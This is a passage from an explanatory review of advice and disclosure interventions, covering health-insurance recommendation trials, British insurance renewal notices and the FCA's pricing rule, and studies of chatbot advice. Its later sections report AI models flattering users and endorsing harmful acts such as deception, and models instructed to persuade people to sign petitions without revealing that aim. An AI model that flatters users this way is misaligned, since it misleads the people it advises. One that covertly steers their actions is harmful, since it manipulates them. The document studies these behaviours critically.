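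Gruber and colleagues calculated excess costs with Picwell's own predictions, so a broker who followed the tool would appear to improve even if its predictions were poor. All four also owned stakes in Picwell. Switching rates are a useful check because they are not calculated from those predictions. About 4.0% of customers with green-rated plans switched the following year, compared with 7.1% of those with lower-rated plans. Customers whom the exchange happened to assign to brokers with higher-scoring recommendations were also less likely to switch. This suggests that the score captured something customers cared about, although people also keep bad plans out of inertia.

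The exchange paid brokers the same bonus whichever Medicare Advantage plan a customer chose. Many American insurance brokers earn commissions that vary by insurer, so they might use the same tool less faithfully. Gruber and colleagues also found that as the tool improved choices, more of the sicker customers chose generous plans, which can raise premiums for the other customers in those plans.

### A recommendation with all the facts in view

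An experiment in Virginia shows how much a recommendation can help even when people can see all the relevant facts. For *Can Plan Recommendations Improve the Coverage Decisions of Vulnerable Populations*, Barnes, Hanoch and Rice (2016) recruited 656 adults under 65 in rural areas, most of them African American and many on low incomes. Participants chose insurance for two imaginary years in a market modelled on those created by the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded American health insurance. They could choose one of six plans or go without insurance, and lower costs earned them more real money.

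In the second year, participants who had been ill in the first faced an 80% chance of needing $20,000 of hospital care. The screen showed what each plan would cost them if they were ill and if they stayed healthy:

| | Cost if healthy | Cost if ill | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest basic plan | $113 | $6,463 | 0.2 × $113 + 0.8 × $6,463 = $5,193 |
| Cheapest generous plan | $1,205 | $4,205 | 0.2 × $1,205 + 0.8 × $4,205 = $3,605 |

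Participants had to work out the last column themselves. Many would have found this difficult, as their average score on a three-question test of numerical skill was 0.54. Barnes and colleagues randomly assigned them to see either no recommendation or a statement recommending the type of plan with the lowest expected cost. The statement attributed the advice to their doctor, to the government, or to the choices of 90% of people with the same risk.

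Of the participants, 32% chose the best plan without a recommendation and 53% did with one, a gain of 21 percentage points after adjustment for participants' characteristics. The share was 57% when the advice came from the government, 54% when it came from a doctor and 47% when it was based on other people's choices. The recommendations helped people with weaker numerical skills more, which fits the idea that people used them in place of a calculation.

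Giving good advice was easier in the experiment than it is in real life. Barnes and colleagues set the chance of illness themselves, so they knew which plan was best, and participants did not have to worry about losing their doctor. The stakes were also small, since recommendations raised the average payment by only about $2. The experiment shows that people will follow advice, but it did not test whether they can tell good advice from bad, because every recommendation was correct.

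### An email that almost everyone ignored

A much larger trial in California tested advice when people had real insurance and many other demands on their attention. In 2021, the federal government temporarily gave people on unemployment benefits access to "silver 94" plans, which cover 94% of medical costs. A visit to a family doctor cost $5 under a silver 94 plan and $65 under a common cheaper type of plan, and the yearly limit on what a person had to pay for care was $1,000 instead of $8,200.

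In *Health Plan Switching and Health Care Utilization*, Lovchikova, Feher and Lian (2024) studied 42,470 households that qualified for a silver 94 plan but had other types of plan. All of them received an official notice about the change, and a randomly chosen three quarters also received two emails. The emails said that a silver 94 plan could cost as little as $1 a month, listed its charges, explained how to switch, and said that 90% of people who qualified for one chose it.

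By the end of July, 7.2% of the households sent emails had switched to a silver 94 plan, compared with 4.1% of the control group. The emails were worth sending, since they cost about one cent per household and led nearly 1,000 households to switch. But the 3.1-point effect is much smaller than the 21 points in Virginia, where people had come to a library or research centre to choose insurance and saw the recommendation while choosing.

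The emails also seem to have affected medical care. In the second half of the year, 58.1% of emailed households visited a doctor or other practitioner, compared with 56.8% of the control group. The difference of 1.3 percentage points is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.4), but it is surprisingly large. If it came entirely from the extra households that switched, about 42% of them (1.3 ÷ 3.1) must have made a visit only because they had the new plan. The true effect is probably nearer the bottom of the interval, unless the emails also prompted visits by people who didn't switch. Lovchikova and colleagues found no detectable change in prescriptions, emergency visits or hospital stays.

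Personal contact may work better than email. *Effect of Personalized Outreach on Medicaid to Marketplace Coverage Transitions* describes a trial with 2,173 Californian households that were losing Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Email reminders alone did not increase enrolment in a new plan. Phone calls and emails together raised it by 6.9 percentage points, from 14.5% in the control group. Enrolment was 4.4 points higher with calls alone, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial was too small to show whether adding emails to the calls made a difference.

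In 2021, California automatically moved 65,479 people from less generous silver plans to the silver 94 plans they qualified for, rather than relying on persuasion, according to *Automating benefits delivery* (Lian, Lovchikova and Feher, 2024).

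## Insurance renewal notices in Britain and the pricing rule that followed

Most home and motor insurance policies in Britain renew automatically each year. About a month beforehand, the insurer sends a notice with the new price, and customers who do nothing pay it. This keeps people insured if they forget to renew, but it also lets insurers charge more to people who don't compare prices. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, first tried to fix this by improving the notices. It then restricted renewal prices less than five years after the new notices became compulsory.

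### Why loyal customers paid more

Adams, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *Encouraging consumers to act at renewal*, obtained average prices from three home insurers. Customers who had stayed for five years paid about 70% more than new customers. The long-standing customers did not seem to cost more to insure, since expected claims did not rise with how long a customer had stayed at the one home insurer where the researchers could check.

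The FCA calls this practice price walking. Insurers attracted new customers with discounts, sometimes charging less than cost, and then raised the price at each renewal. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2019) describes how insurers decided whom to charge more. Most used statistical models to predict how likely each customer was to leave at different prices. Their pricing models used from under 50 to over 400 pieces of information, which could include the customer's web browser and the time of day they bought the policy.

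Competition does not necessarily protect loyal customers, because insurers can use the extra profit from them to fund discounts for new ones. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers who each cost £200 a year to cover. Fifty always renew and pay £260, and 50 switch every year and pay £140, so the insurer breaks even. Now suppose 10 of the loyal customers start switching after getting a better notice. The remaining 40 still pay £60 more than they cost, or £2,400 in total, which lets the insurer charge each of the 60 switchers £160, £40 below cost. The 10 people who acted save £100 each, the 50 who were already switching pay £20 more, and the 40 who ignored the notice save nothing.

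The example assumes the insurer keeps its renewal price at £260. If the insurer expects a clearer notice to drive customers away, it may lower that price, which would also benefit customers who never read the notice.

### Testing the notices

Between July 2014 and February 2015, Adams and colleagues tested new notices on about 300,000 customers of one home insurer and two motor insurers. The comparison group got the insurer's standard letter. Other customers got one of several changes:

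- last year's premium printed beside the new one
- a leaflet from the Money Advice Service, a public body, on how to shop around
- a glossary of insurance terms
- a letter with bullet points or simpler wording
- a reminder by letter, email or text message two weeks after the notice

Not every insurer tested every version. The insurers assigned customers to versions by a digit in their postcode or policy number. This is not strictly random, but the groups were similar in age, sex and price changes.

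| | Home: buildings and contents | Home: contents only | First motor insurer | Second motor insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers (approximate) | 160,000 | 105,000 | 29,000 | 9,000 |
| Average price change at renewal | Over +5% | Over +5% | 0% | +5% |
| Switched or negotiated after the standard letter | 18–28% | 8–18% | 47% | 23% (switching only) |
| Effect of showing last year's premium, percentage points | +3.2 | +0.4 (not significant) | −1.1 (not significant) | −1.6 (not significant) |

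The home insurer's exact switching and negotiation rates are confidential, but the 3.2-percentage-point effect means that between 11% and 18% more customers with combined buildings and contents cover switched or negotiated a lower price. About 70% of the increase came from people switching and the rest from people negotiating. The effect was 1.2 points among the quarter of customers with the smallest percentage price rises and 4.7 points in each of the two quarters with the largest rises.

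When the researchers surveyed home insurance customers who had received the standard letter and renewed, only 19% could recall the premium they had paid the year before to within 10%, and 58% did not know it at all. Printing the figure in the letter saved customers from having to find an old document.

The other changes did little. Neither leaflet had a detectable effect on switching or negotiating, nor did the reminders, which only the first motor insurer tested. Bullet points reduced switching and negotiating by 1 percentage point at the home insurer. The shopping guide failed even though many home customers seemed to misjudge what shopping around involved. Half of those who had not shopped around thought it would take over an hour, but only 31% of those who had done it spent that long. Only 2% of those who had not shopped around thought they could have saved more than £50, but 59% of those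 who negotiated a lower price saved at least that much. People who negotiated successfully may have had more to gain, so this second comparison may exaggerate how much customers underestimated the savings.

The motor results probably differ because many of those customers already shopped around and they faced smaller price rises. At the first motor insurer, two thirds of survey respondents in the comparison group said they had shopped around, although only 7% of the customers selected for the survey responded. Showing last year's premium raised that share by 7 percentage points without increasing switching. Some people may have looked and found that they already had a good deal.

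Adams and colleagues could not measure how much switchers saved. In the survey, 88% of home customers who switched said their new policy covered at least as much as the old one, so most of them probably did not save money by accepting less cover. Even with last year's premium on the notice, roughly seven in ten or more of the home customers with combined cover simply renewed.

The notice also gave little warning to people who were already overpaying. If someone's premium has risen for years and now goes up by 1%, they see two similar prices, both too high. Among customers with combined cover, the new notice raised switching and negotiating by about 3.6 percentage points at the first renewal, but by less than 1 point among people who had renewed nine or more times. Adams and colleagues suggest this could be because long-standing customers faced smaller price rises.

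They considered showing what a similar new customer would pay, which would have exposed the loyalty penalty directly, but thought this might be too complicated and have unintended consequences. Unlike the Medicare letter, the notice therefore did not indicate what else was available.

### A national disclosure rule

From April 2017, the FCA required insurers to show last year's premium on renewal notices, with a message encouraging customers to check their cover and shop around. Insurers had to add another message about shopping around for customers renewing for at least the fourth time. According to the FCA's *An evaluation of our general insurance renewal transparency intervention*, customers saved about £185 million a year as a result, with a plausible range of £39 million to £330 million. The rule cost around £4 million a year.

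Switching and negotiating increased in motor insurance, where the trials had found no effect, and fell in home insurance, where they had found the largest effect. Frontier Economics' *Notice the difference* calls this almost the opposite of the trial result. Home insurance customers still saved money because insurers raised renewal prices by less than they otherwise would have.

The trials could not have shown this because they randomly varied the letter while the prices customers faced stayed the same on average. A national rule gave every insurer a reason to reconsider its prices, since customers would now see any increase. If insurers avoided the large rises that had provoked the strongest response in the trial, fewer home customers would have had a reason to leave.

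The FCA's *Anticipation and reaction* offers another explanation. Home customers said they would need to save £29 to make switching worthwhile, but the average increase on their notices was only £16. Motor customers said they would need to save £32, and their average increase was £60. The small increase may have led home customers to think they had little to gain by switching. But the increase since last year is a poor guide to the possible saving. A person whose premium has gone from £250 to £266 might find the same cover elsewhere for £180.

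The national estimates are less certain than the trial results because the rule applied to all insurers at once, so the FCA had to estimate what would have happened without it, using 22 million transactions. Pet insurance renewal prices rose faster than the FCA estimated they would have without the rule, and the FCA could not establish why.

### Why the FCA went further

In October 2019, the FCA reported that 6 million home and motor policyholders had paid high prices in 2018, when the disclosure rule was already in force. Paying the average for their risk would have saved them £1.2 billion, or about £200 each. That is more than six times the estimated yearly saving from the disclosure rule. Some people who had been with their insurer for less than four years also paid high prices, so loyalty was not the only cause.

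Lack of knowledge was part of the problem. Insurers earned profit margins about 6 percentage points higher on home insurance customers who seemed unaware of how insurers set prices than on other home insurance customers, though the difference in motor insurance was only 1 point. But some customers knew they could get a better deal and thought it was not worth the trouble. In home insurance, margins on these customers were 14 points higher than on those who believed they already had one of the cheapest deals. A notice would help customers who thought switching was not worth the trouble only if they had underestimated how much they could save.

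Disclosure also works partly by encouraging people to search and switch, which takes effort that customers valued at about £38 a time for home insurance and £42 for motor. Insurers spent heavily on winning new customers too, and the FCA put the total cost at £2.3 billion a year. Some shopping around keeps insurers competitive, but much of this effort and spending went into avoiding or exploiting price walking.

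The FCA considered banning automatic renewal and automatically moving overpaying customers to cheaper policies, but decided to restrict renewal prices instead. Under the rules in the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* (2021), an insurer may not quote a renewing home or motor customer more than it would charge an equivalent new customer. The rule took effect on 1 January 2022. Insurers also had to make it easier to cancel automatic renewal.

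The pricing rule is a directive intervention because it changes the price people pay if they do nothing. The new-customer price that Adams and colleagues had been reluctant to print on a notice became the legal maximum for a renewal quote. But the rule does not cap the new-customer price itself. An insurer that would charge a new customer £300 can quote an equivalent renewing customer £300, even if a competitor charges £200, so people can still save by shopping around.

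### What happened to prices

Chan, Maxwell and colleagues at the FCA collected data on millions of policies from 16 home insurance firms and 13 motor insurance firms for the latest evaluation, *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (2025).

| Average price | 2019–2021 | January 2022 to March 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £177 | £222 | +£46 |
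| Home, existing customers | £272 | £272 | Less than −£1 |
| Motor, new customers | £458 | £569 | +£111 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437 | £460 | +£23 |

In home insurance, the gap between the average prices paid by existing and new customers fell from £95 to £49, almost entirely because new customers paid more. Existing customers' average price stayed flat while inflation was high, so it fell in real terms, which the table does not show.

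In motor insurance, new customers already paid slightly more than existing ones before the rule, and the gap widened afterwards. Chan and colleagues consider this a success because new customers are riskier on average. Before the rule, existing customers paid almost as much despite being cheaper to insure, so insurers earned higher margins from them. After the rule, margins rose much less with the length of time a customer had stayed.

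Changes in average prices cannot be attributed to the rule alone, because inflation, changes in driving after the pandemic and a broader consumer protection rule introduced in 2023 also affected the market. The rule applied to all insurers, so Chan and colleagues had no exempt group for comparison. Instead, they grouped similar policies and measured how steeply margins in each group rose with customer tenure before 2022. If the rule lowered prices, average prices should have fallen most, or risen least, in the groups where price walking had been steepest. For example, if prices rose by £50 in those groups and by £60 in groups with no price walking, the researchers would attribute the £10 difference to the rule.

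By this method, the rule lowered the average motor premium by £6.63, or just over 1%, with a range of £0.68 to £12.59. Over ten years, it would save motor customers about £1.6 billion, compared with the £2.5 billion the FCA had predicted. The researchers found no significant effect on average home insurance prices, although the FCA had expected savings there too.

The method assumes that prices in both kinds of group would have followed the same trend without the rule. They did so before 2022, which supports the assumption, but inflation or the pandemic could have affected the groups differently afterwards. The rule may also have changed competition across the whole market, and the comparison would miss any part of that effect common to all groups.

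The evidence that the rule reduced price walking is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made insurance cheaper overall. In home insurance, it may mainly have moved costs from loyal customers to new ones. That could still be fairer, but Chan and colleagues could not tell whether the people who gained were vulnerable customers who struggled to shop around or wealthy ones who had not bothered. The FCA had expected older people who renewed regularly to benefit and younger people who switched often to pay more.

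The rule's effects were also in addition to any effects of the 2017 notices. Nobody tested the rule without those notices, or tested a notice showing the new-customer price, so the British evidence cannot show that a better disclosure would have failed.

### Switching and the quality of cover

Chan and colleagues had no direct data on shopping around, so they measured the share of customers who left their insurer. Between 2020 and 2022, that share fell from 26% to 25% in home insurance and rose from 39% to 40% in motor insurance. Newer customers became more likely to leave, and long-standing customers became less likely to.

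The researchers conclude that switching became easier and that fewer people felt the need to switch. The pattern fits that explanation, but the researchers did not know why people left or how long they spent searching, and some of those who left may have stopped buying insurance. Comparison shopping seems to have continued under the rule, as the share of policies sold through price comparison websites rose from 35% to 39% in home insurance and from 60% to 66% in motor insurance.

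An insurer can also comply with the rule and still favour new customers, for example by launching a cheap new brand while keeping prices high for customers of its old one, or by selling a basic version of a policy at a lower price. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the comparison site Go.Compare showing that the number of basic "essentials" car policies almost tripled after the rule began. Fairer Finance, a British consumer group, criticised the FCA for distancing itself from the idea that the rule had sped up this move towards more basic cover. The rising cost of living may also have increased demand for cheaper policies. Chan and colleagues found no general reduction in the features that policies included, but a quarter of the firms in their sample did not sell essentials policies.

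## Personal advice from chatbots

When people ask a chatbot whether to change careers or how to end a quarrel with a sister, there is no lifetime cost to calculate, and the chatbot has little information beyond what they type. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of LLM users regularly ask for personal advice. Its trial is the largest test so far of what people do with the advice.

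### Asking people whether they followed the advice

Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In July 2025, they recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each person chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered 16 questions about it, and then had a 20-minute text conversation with GPT-4o, one of the most popular consumer models at the time.

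The researchers randomly assigned people to nine conditions. In eight of them, GPT-4o discussed the person's problem. These eight covered every combination of three changes to the model's instructions:

- an emphasis on safe practice, or only minimal safety instructions
- a request for specific, actionable advice, or for general advice
- access to the person's demographic details and survey answers, or no access

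In the ninth condition, the control, people talked to the chatbot about their hobbies or interests. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later for a second survey.

In that survey, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem and 59.5% of the control group said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

The control group's answers may have been true. The hobby chatbot also made suggestions, in about 40% of its messages, and someone who likes board games may well have tried one it mentioned. But the figure shows how easily people can say yes to this question. A yes could mean a job application or one early night. Some people would have done the same thing without the conversation. Someone who wants to talk about getting fitter, for example, will probably be told to exercise, and may have been about to start anyway. Others may have misremembered, or given the answer they thought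 the researchers wanted.

Randomisation supports only the difference of about 16 percentage points, so the 75.6% is not the effect of the advice. The difference measures how discussing a problem instead of a hobby affected what people later said they did. To measure changes in behaviour, a trial would need to ask everyone the same factual question, such as whether they had applied for a job, and include people who had not talked to a chatbot. The Californian trial of insurance emails did something similar by comparing doctor visits in both groups.

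Luettgau and colleagues also found that more than 60% of people reported following even high-stakes advice. They worry that users do not become more cautious when the stakes are higher. That would be a serious problem, but the trial did not randomize the stakes, and people facing a large decision may have partly made up their minds before asking.

The effect of personal data is easier to interpret because both groups discussed a problem and answered the same question about it. Giving the chatbot access to personal details raised the share of people who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, with a plausible range for the increase of roughly 0 to 8 percentage points. The effect may be small partly because people in the other group could tell the chatbot about themselves during the conversation. The instructions about safety and actionable advice made no reliable difference.

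### No lasting gain in well-being

The researchers combined ten questionnaires, covering mood, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life, into a single well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby. By the second survey the difference had disappeared. People advised by a chatbot with access to personal data later scored slightly higher than those advised by one without it, but no higher than those who had discussed a hobby.

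People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who said they had not. The same was true in the control group, so following advice about the problem was probably not the reason. People who are ready to make changes may both act on suggestions and feel better, whatever the suggestions are.

The trial had no group that skipped the conversation, so it cannot show whether the advice was better than no advice. A twenty-minute conversation is also a small intervention to measure with a score that covers most of a person's life. For example, someone could settle a dispute with a manager and still sleep badly.

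Poor advice does not seem to be the explanation. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, to compare replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline. The raters, who did not know who had written each reply, ranked those from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human replies, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. But they were predicting that benefit, and nobody checked whether the replies would have helped the people who wrote the posts. Neither study tested medical, financial or other technical questions, where an error could have serious consequences.

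### A donation with real money

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, avoided self-reports by asking people to make a decision with money at stake. About 150 of the 572 participants acted as advisers. The rest entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers said that the money was real and that they would carry out the winner's decision.

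Before deciding, people chatted with ChatGPT-5.5, chatted with another participant, or received no advice, according to random assignment.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Another person | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| Trustworthiness of adviser, out of 7 | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| How convincing the advice was, average rating | 5.01 | 3.45 | – |
| Words the adviser wrote | 525 | 65 | – |
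| Advisers who affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | – |
| Average donation suggested, if any | £36.7 | £35.9 | – |

People found the AI far more trustworthy and convincing, but donations did not differ reliably between the three groups. Chatbots instructed to persuade have got more people to sign petitions, but ChatGPT had no instruction in this study to push people in either direction.

The paper's full title says that neither kind of advice changes behaviour, which is slightly too strong. The test results imply that, compared with no advice, the AI's effect on donations was between a reduction of about £10, a third of the average donation, and an increase of about £1. Maier and colleagues' own analysis found only weak evidence that the AI made no difference.

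People in the two advice groups also named a provisional amount before the conversation, and their final decisions stayed close to it. Naming an amount first may have made them less willing to change it. The group without advice made only a final decision.

The human advisers were a weak comparison. They were paid strangers who typed an average of 65 words, and only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human. A friend who knew the person well might have earned more trust than either a stranger or a chatbot. The ratings still show that finding an adviser convincing is not the same as changing one's behavior because of the advice.

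### How the AI's suggestions moved towards the user's

When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, whether they addressed it as a participant or as an adviser. In conversations with participants, it named an amount about 64% of the time, and the average was £36.7.

The human advisers suggested nearly the same figure. Theirs is unsurprising, because they came from the same pool of people as those they advised. The model started from a very different position but reached nearly the same figure, and Maier and colleagues attribute this to the model accommodating the user's perspective.

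Suppose a woman says she is thinking of giving £30. The model might tell her that £30 is generous, explain how many mosquito nets it would buy, and add that £40 would be reasonable too. Each reply builds on her figure, so giving the full £97 never comes up. The transcripts are consistent with this, since 87% of the AI advisers explicitly or implicitly affirmed the person's plan and none openly challenged it.

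The evidence is indirect, however. A better test would check whether the model's suggestion rose and fell with the amount each person first mentioned. The model may also treat a real person who wants to keep some of the money as a different problem from the abstract question. In either case, a developer who tests a model with single questions could be misled about the advice it gives in conversation.

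Going along with the user did little harm here, because how much to give away is a matter of values and nobody was making a factual mistake. Going along matters more when the user is wrong about the facts.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an adviser's tendency to agree with or reassure the person asking, whether or not that is warranted. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so training can reward sycophancy.

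Early research on sycophancy looked mostly at factual claims, such as whether a model would accept that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader kind, called social sycophancy, in which the model affirms a person's actions or self-image. A model can do this while contradicting what the person said, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes "I think I did something wrong".

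Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* includes an example from the study in which a user asked whether it was wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on three sets of prompts. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. On Reddit posts where other users had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. On statements describing harmful acts, including deception and forgery, they endorsed the act 47% of the time. The study reports that, overall, models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This appears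 to mean percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

That zero was also guaranteed, because the researchers chose posts that readers had condemned. Maier and colleagues object that Reddit users are unusually argumentative, which would make any chatbot look agreeable by comparison. But in their own experiment, they gave human advisers nearly the same instructions as the AI and still found a gap of 40 percentage points, using a looser measure that included implicit approval.

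Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see how this affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical.

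After the live conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were about 1.5 to 3 times as large in the imagined conflicts, where people had no history with the other person and less reason to hold a firm view. In their letters to the other person, about 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

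Participants rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality and were more willing to use that chatbot again. According to Stanford, they considered both kinds of chatbot equally objective. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not weaken its effect on their judgement, so labelling AI advice would probably do little to protect them.

Everyone in the study received either endorsement or criticism. Without a group that received no advice, the study cannot show how much of the difference came from endorsement making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more apologetic. In the live experiment, nobody knew who was at fault, so some people may have been right not to apologise.

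### Can an agreeable adviser correct a mistake?

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how agreement can strengthen a false belief even in someone who reasons perfectly. In the experiment, 557 participants tried to discover a rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people would first guess that the numbers go up by two. A chatbot gave participants a new example after each guess.

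An agreeable chatbot might respond to that guess with 8-10-12, which fits both rules. There are far fewer sets that go up by two than sets of even numbers, so 8-10-12 would be a much more likely example if the first rule were true. If it is ten times as likely, someone who initially thought the two rules equally probable should now be 10/11, or 91%, sure of the first rule, which is wrong. This reasoning would be sound if the chatbot had chosen its example independently, but the person doesn't know that the chatbot chose it to fit the guess.

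In simplified notation, let p(h) be the probability a person gives to a rule h. If people state guesses in proportion to their beliefs and the chatbot then picks examples d to match each guess, the average belief afterwards is

E[p(h | d)] = p(h)

Each person grows surer of their own guess, but the group ends up no closer to the truth than when it began. Examples drawn from the true rule would gradually move everyone towards it.

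The experiment mostly confirmed this. Only 5.9% of people using the normal GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw sets of even numbers chosen without regard to their guess. People using the normal GPT-5.1 also became more confident. When the researchers told the chatbot to contradict people's guesses, 14.1% found the rule, so disagreement alone helped less than evidence that did not depend on the guess.

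Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report a more reassuring result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investing, forecasting share prices and sharing money with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. They then decided after chatting with an AI, after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or without any chat.

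The ordinary AI was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without the AI. If agreement entrenches people, they should have ended up further apart. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected people to move apart. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations.

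Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users discount the flattery. If a colleague praises every plan, you learn nothing from the praise, but a figure she mentions may still be useful. Consistent with this, people converged more when the AI gave more facts and when a larger share of its arguments opposed their views. They converged less with the extra-sycophantic version, but ended up no further apart than with no chat. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the advice helped than the convergence is, because two people may have good reasons to share money differently.

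An agreeable adviser can therefore correct a mistake if it brings in facts from outside the conversation. It is less likely to correct one when it picks evidence to suit the user's guess, as in the number game, or when it has little information beyond the user's account, as in a quarrel. By contrast, the Medicare letter in the Wisconsin trial named the cheapest plan even if the recipient had hoped to hear that the current one was fine.

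The two larger studies may differ on what users want because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism, and their participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with more of it, and their participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and slightly less enjoyable. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) is consistent with both results. Its participants rated an objective chatbot as less respectful than an ordinary one, but rated the ordinary one about the same as two more sycophantic versions. Users may penalise a company for making its chatbot blunter without rewarding it for adding flattery.

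### Talking to the same chatbot every day

All these experiments involved brief contact with a chatbot, but many people use one daily, and it may remember what they said. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that started afresh each day, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, or one that received a profile based on a long survey.

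Over the five days, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to rate it as more competent and useful. Personalisation had no detectable effect on any of these trends. People's stated willingness to act on the day's advice also rose, by about 0.08 points a day on a seven-point scale. Akbulut and colleagues attribute such changes to repeated use, which is plausible, but the topic also changed every day. The last one listed, planning a difficult conversation, lends itself to practical advice more than the first, describing an ideal relationship. The analysis also left out people who quit before the end, some of whom may have liked the chatbot less.

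Personalisation at first made people less willing to act on the advice, by 0.34 points with the memory version and 0.39 with the survey version. By the fifth day, the survey group's deficit had shrunk by about half. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people can find a chatbot intrusive at first if it seems to know them. This cannot explain the memory group's result, because on the first day that chatbot had nothing to remember. The researchers acknowledge in a note that the difference may come from the instructions to personalise, which both versions received.

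The result does not necessarily contradict the 4-point increase that Luettgau and colleagues found. Their participants reported weeks later what they had done, while participants in the DeepMind study reported what they intended to do that day. The two trials also personalised the advice differently. Together, they give little reason to expect that personal data alone will make people much more likely to follow a chatbot's advice.

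Memory may have led people to reveal more. The number of personal details in conversations rose faster in the memory group, although its members did not describe their conversations as more intimate. A chatbot that collects more details could use them to give better advice or to agree with the user more skilfully. Akbulut and colleagues did not test personalisation and sycophancy together.

By the end of the week, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend or an expert such as a therapist. Those using the standard and memory versions had also become less comfortable asking other people than before the study, but those using the survey version had not. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the study cannot establish that the chatbot caused the decline. The difference between versions is firmer evidence, at least for comfort with experts,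 because participants were randomly assigned to a version. On that measure, the survey group scored 0.30 points higher than the standard group.

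## AI conversations that ask people to act

In the experiment where people chose how much of a lottery prize to give away, ChatGPT had no instruction to push donations up or down. But a charity or political campaign that pays for a chatbot will usually want people to take a particular action. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can get people to act, and which ways of arguing work best.

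### Real petitions

They ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. Each person rated their support for one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and tree protection. They then had a text conversation, averaging about seven minutes, with one of several leading models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4. In the treatment groups, the researchers instructed the model to persuade the person to sign without revealing that aim. The control group talked to a model about a neutral subject, such as recycling.

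Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes had to enter their name and email address on a petition page, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and click to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues counted only people who completed every step, although someone could still have typed a false address.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. The petitions, models and instructions all changed between the two, so the larger effect does not show that newer models are more persuasive. In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation about 8 pence more of their study bonus, which ranged from 50 pence to £4.

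These are large effects for a short conversation, but the researchers paid people to take part, and signing a petition takes little effort. The effects may not extend to harder changes, such as a new diet.

### What changed minds and what got signatures

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the treatment conversations to eight strategies:

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Effect on signing, percentage points |
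|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven | +23.7 |
| Planning | Help the person settle when, where and how to act | +21.2 |
| Growing commitment | Move from shared values to a stated intention to a pledge | +20.6 |
| Emotion | Arouse empathy and moral outrage | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
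| Regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Facts about impact | Show what one person's action can achieve | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | Give evidence and expert findings on the cause | +16.2 |

Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for the petition but the weakest way to get signatures. In both experiments, the versions of the conversation that people said taught them more also changed their attitudes more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but they did not produce more signatures.

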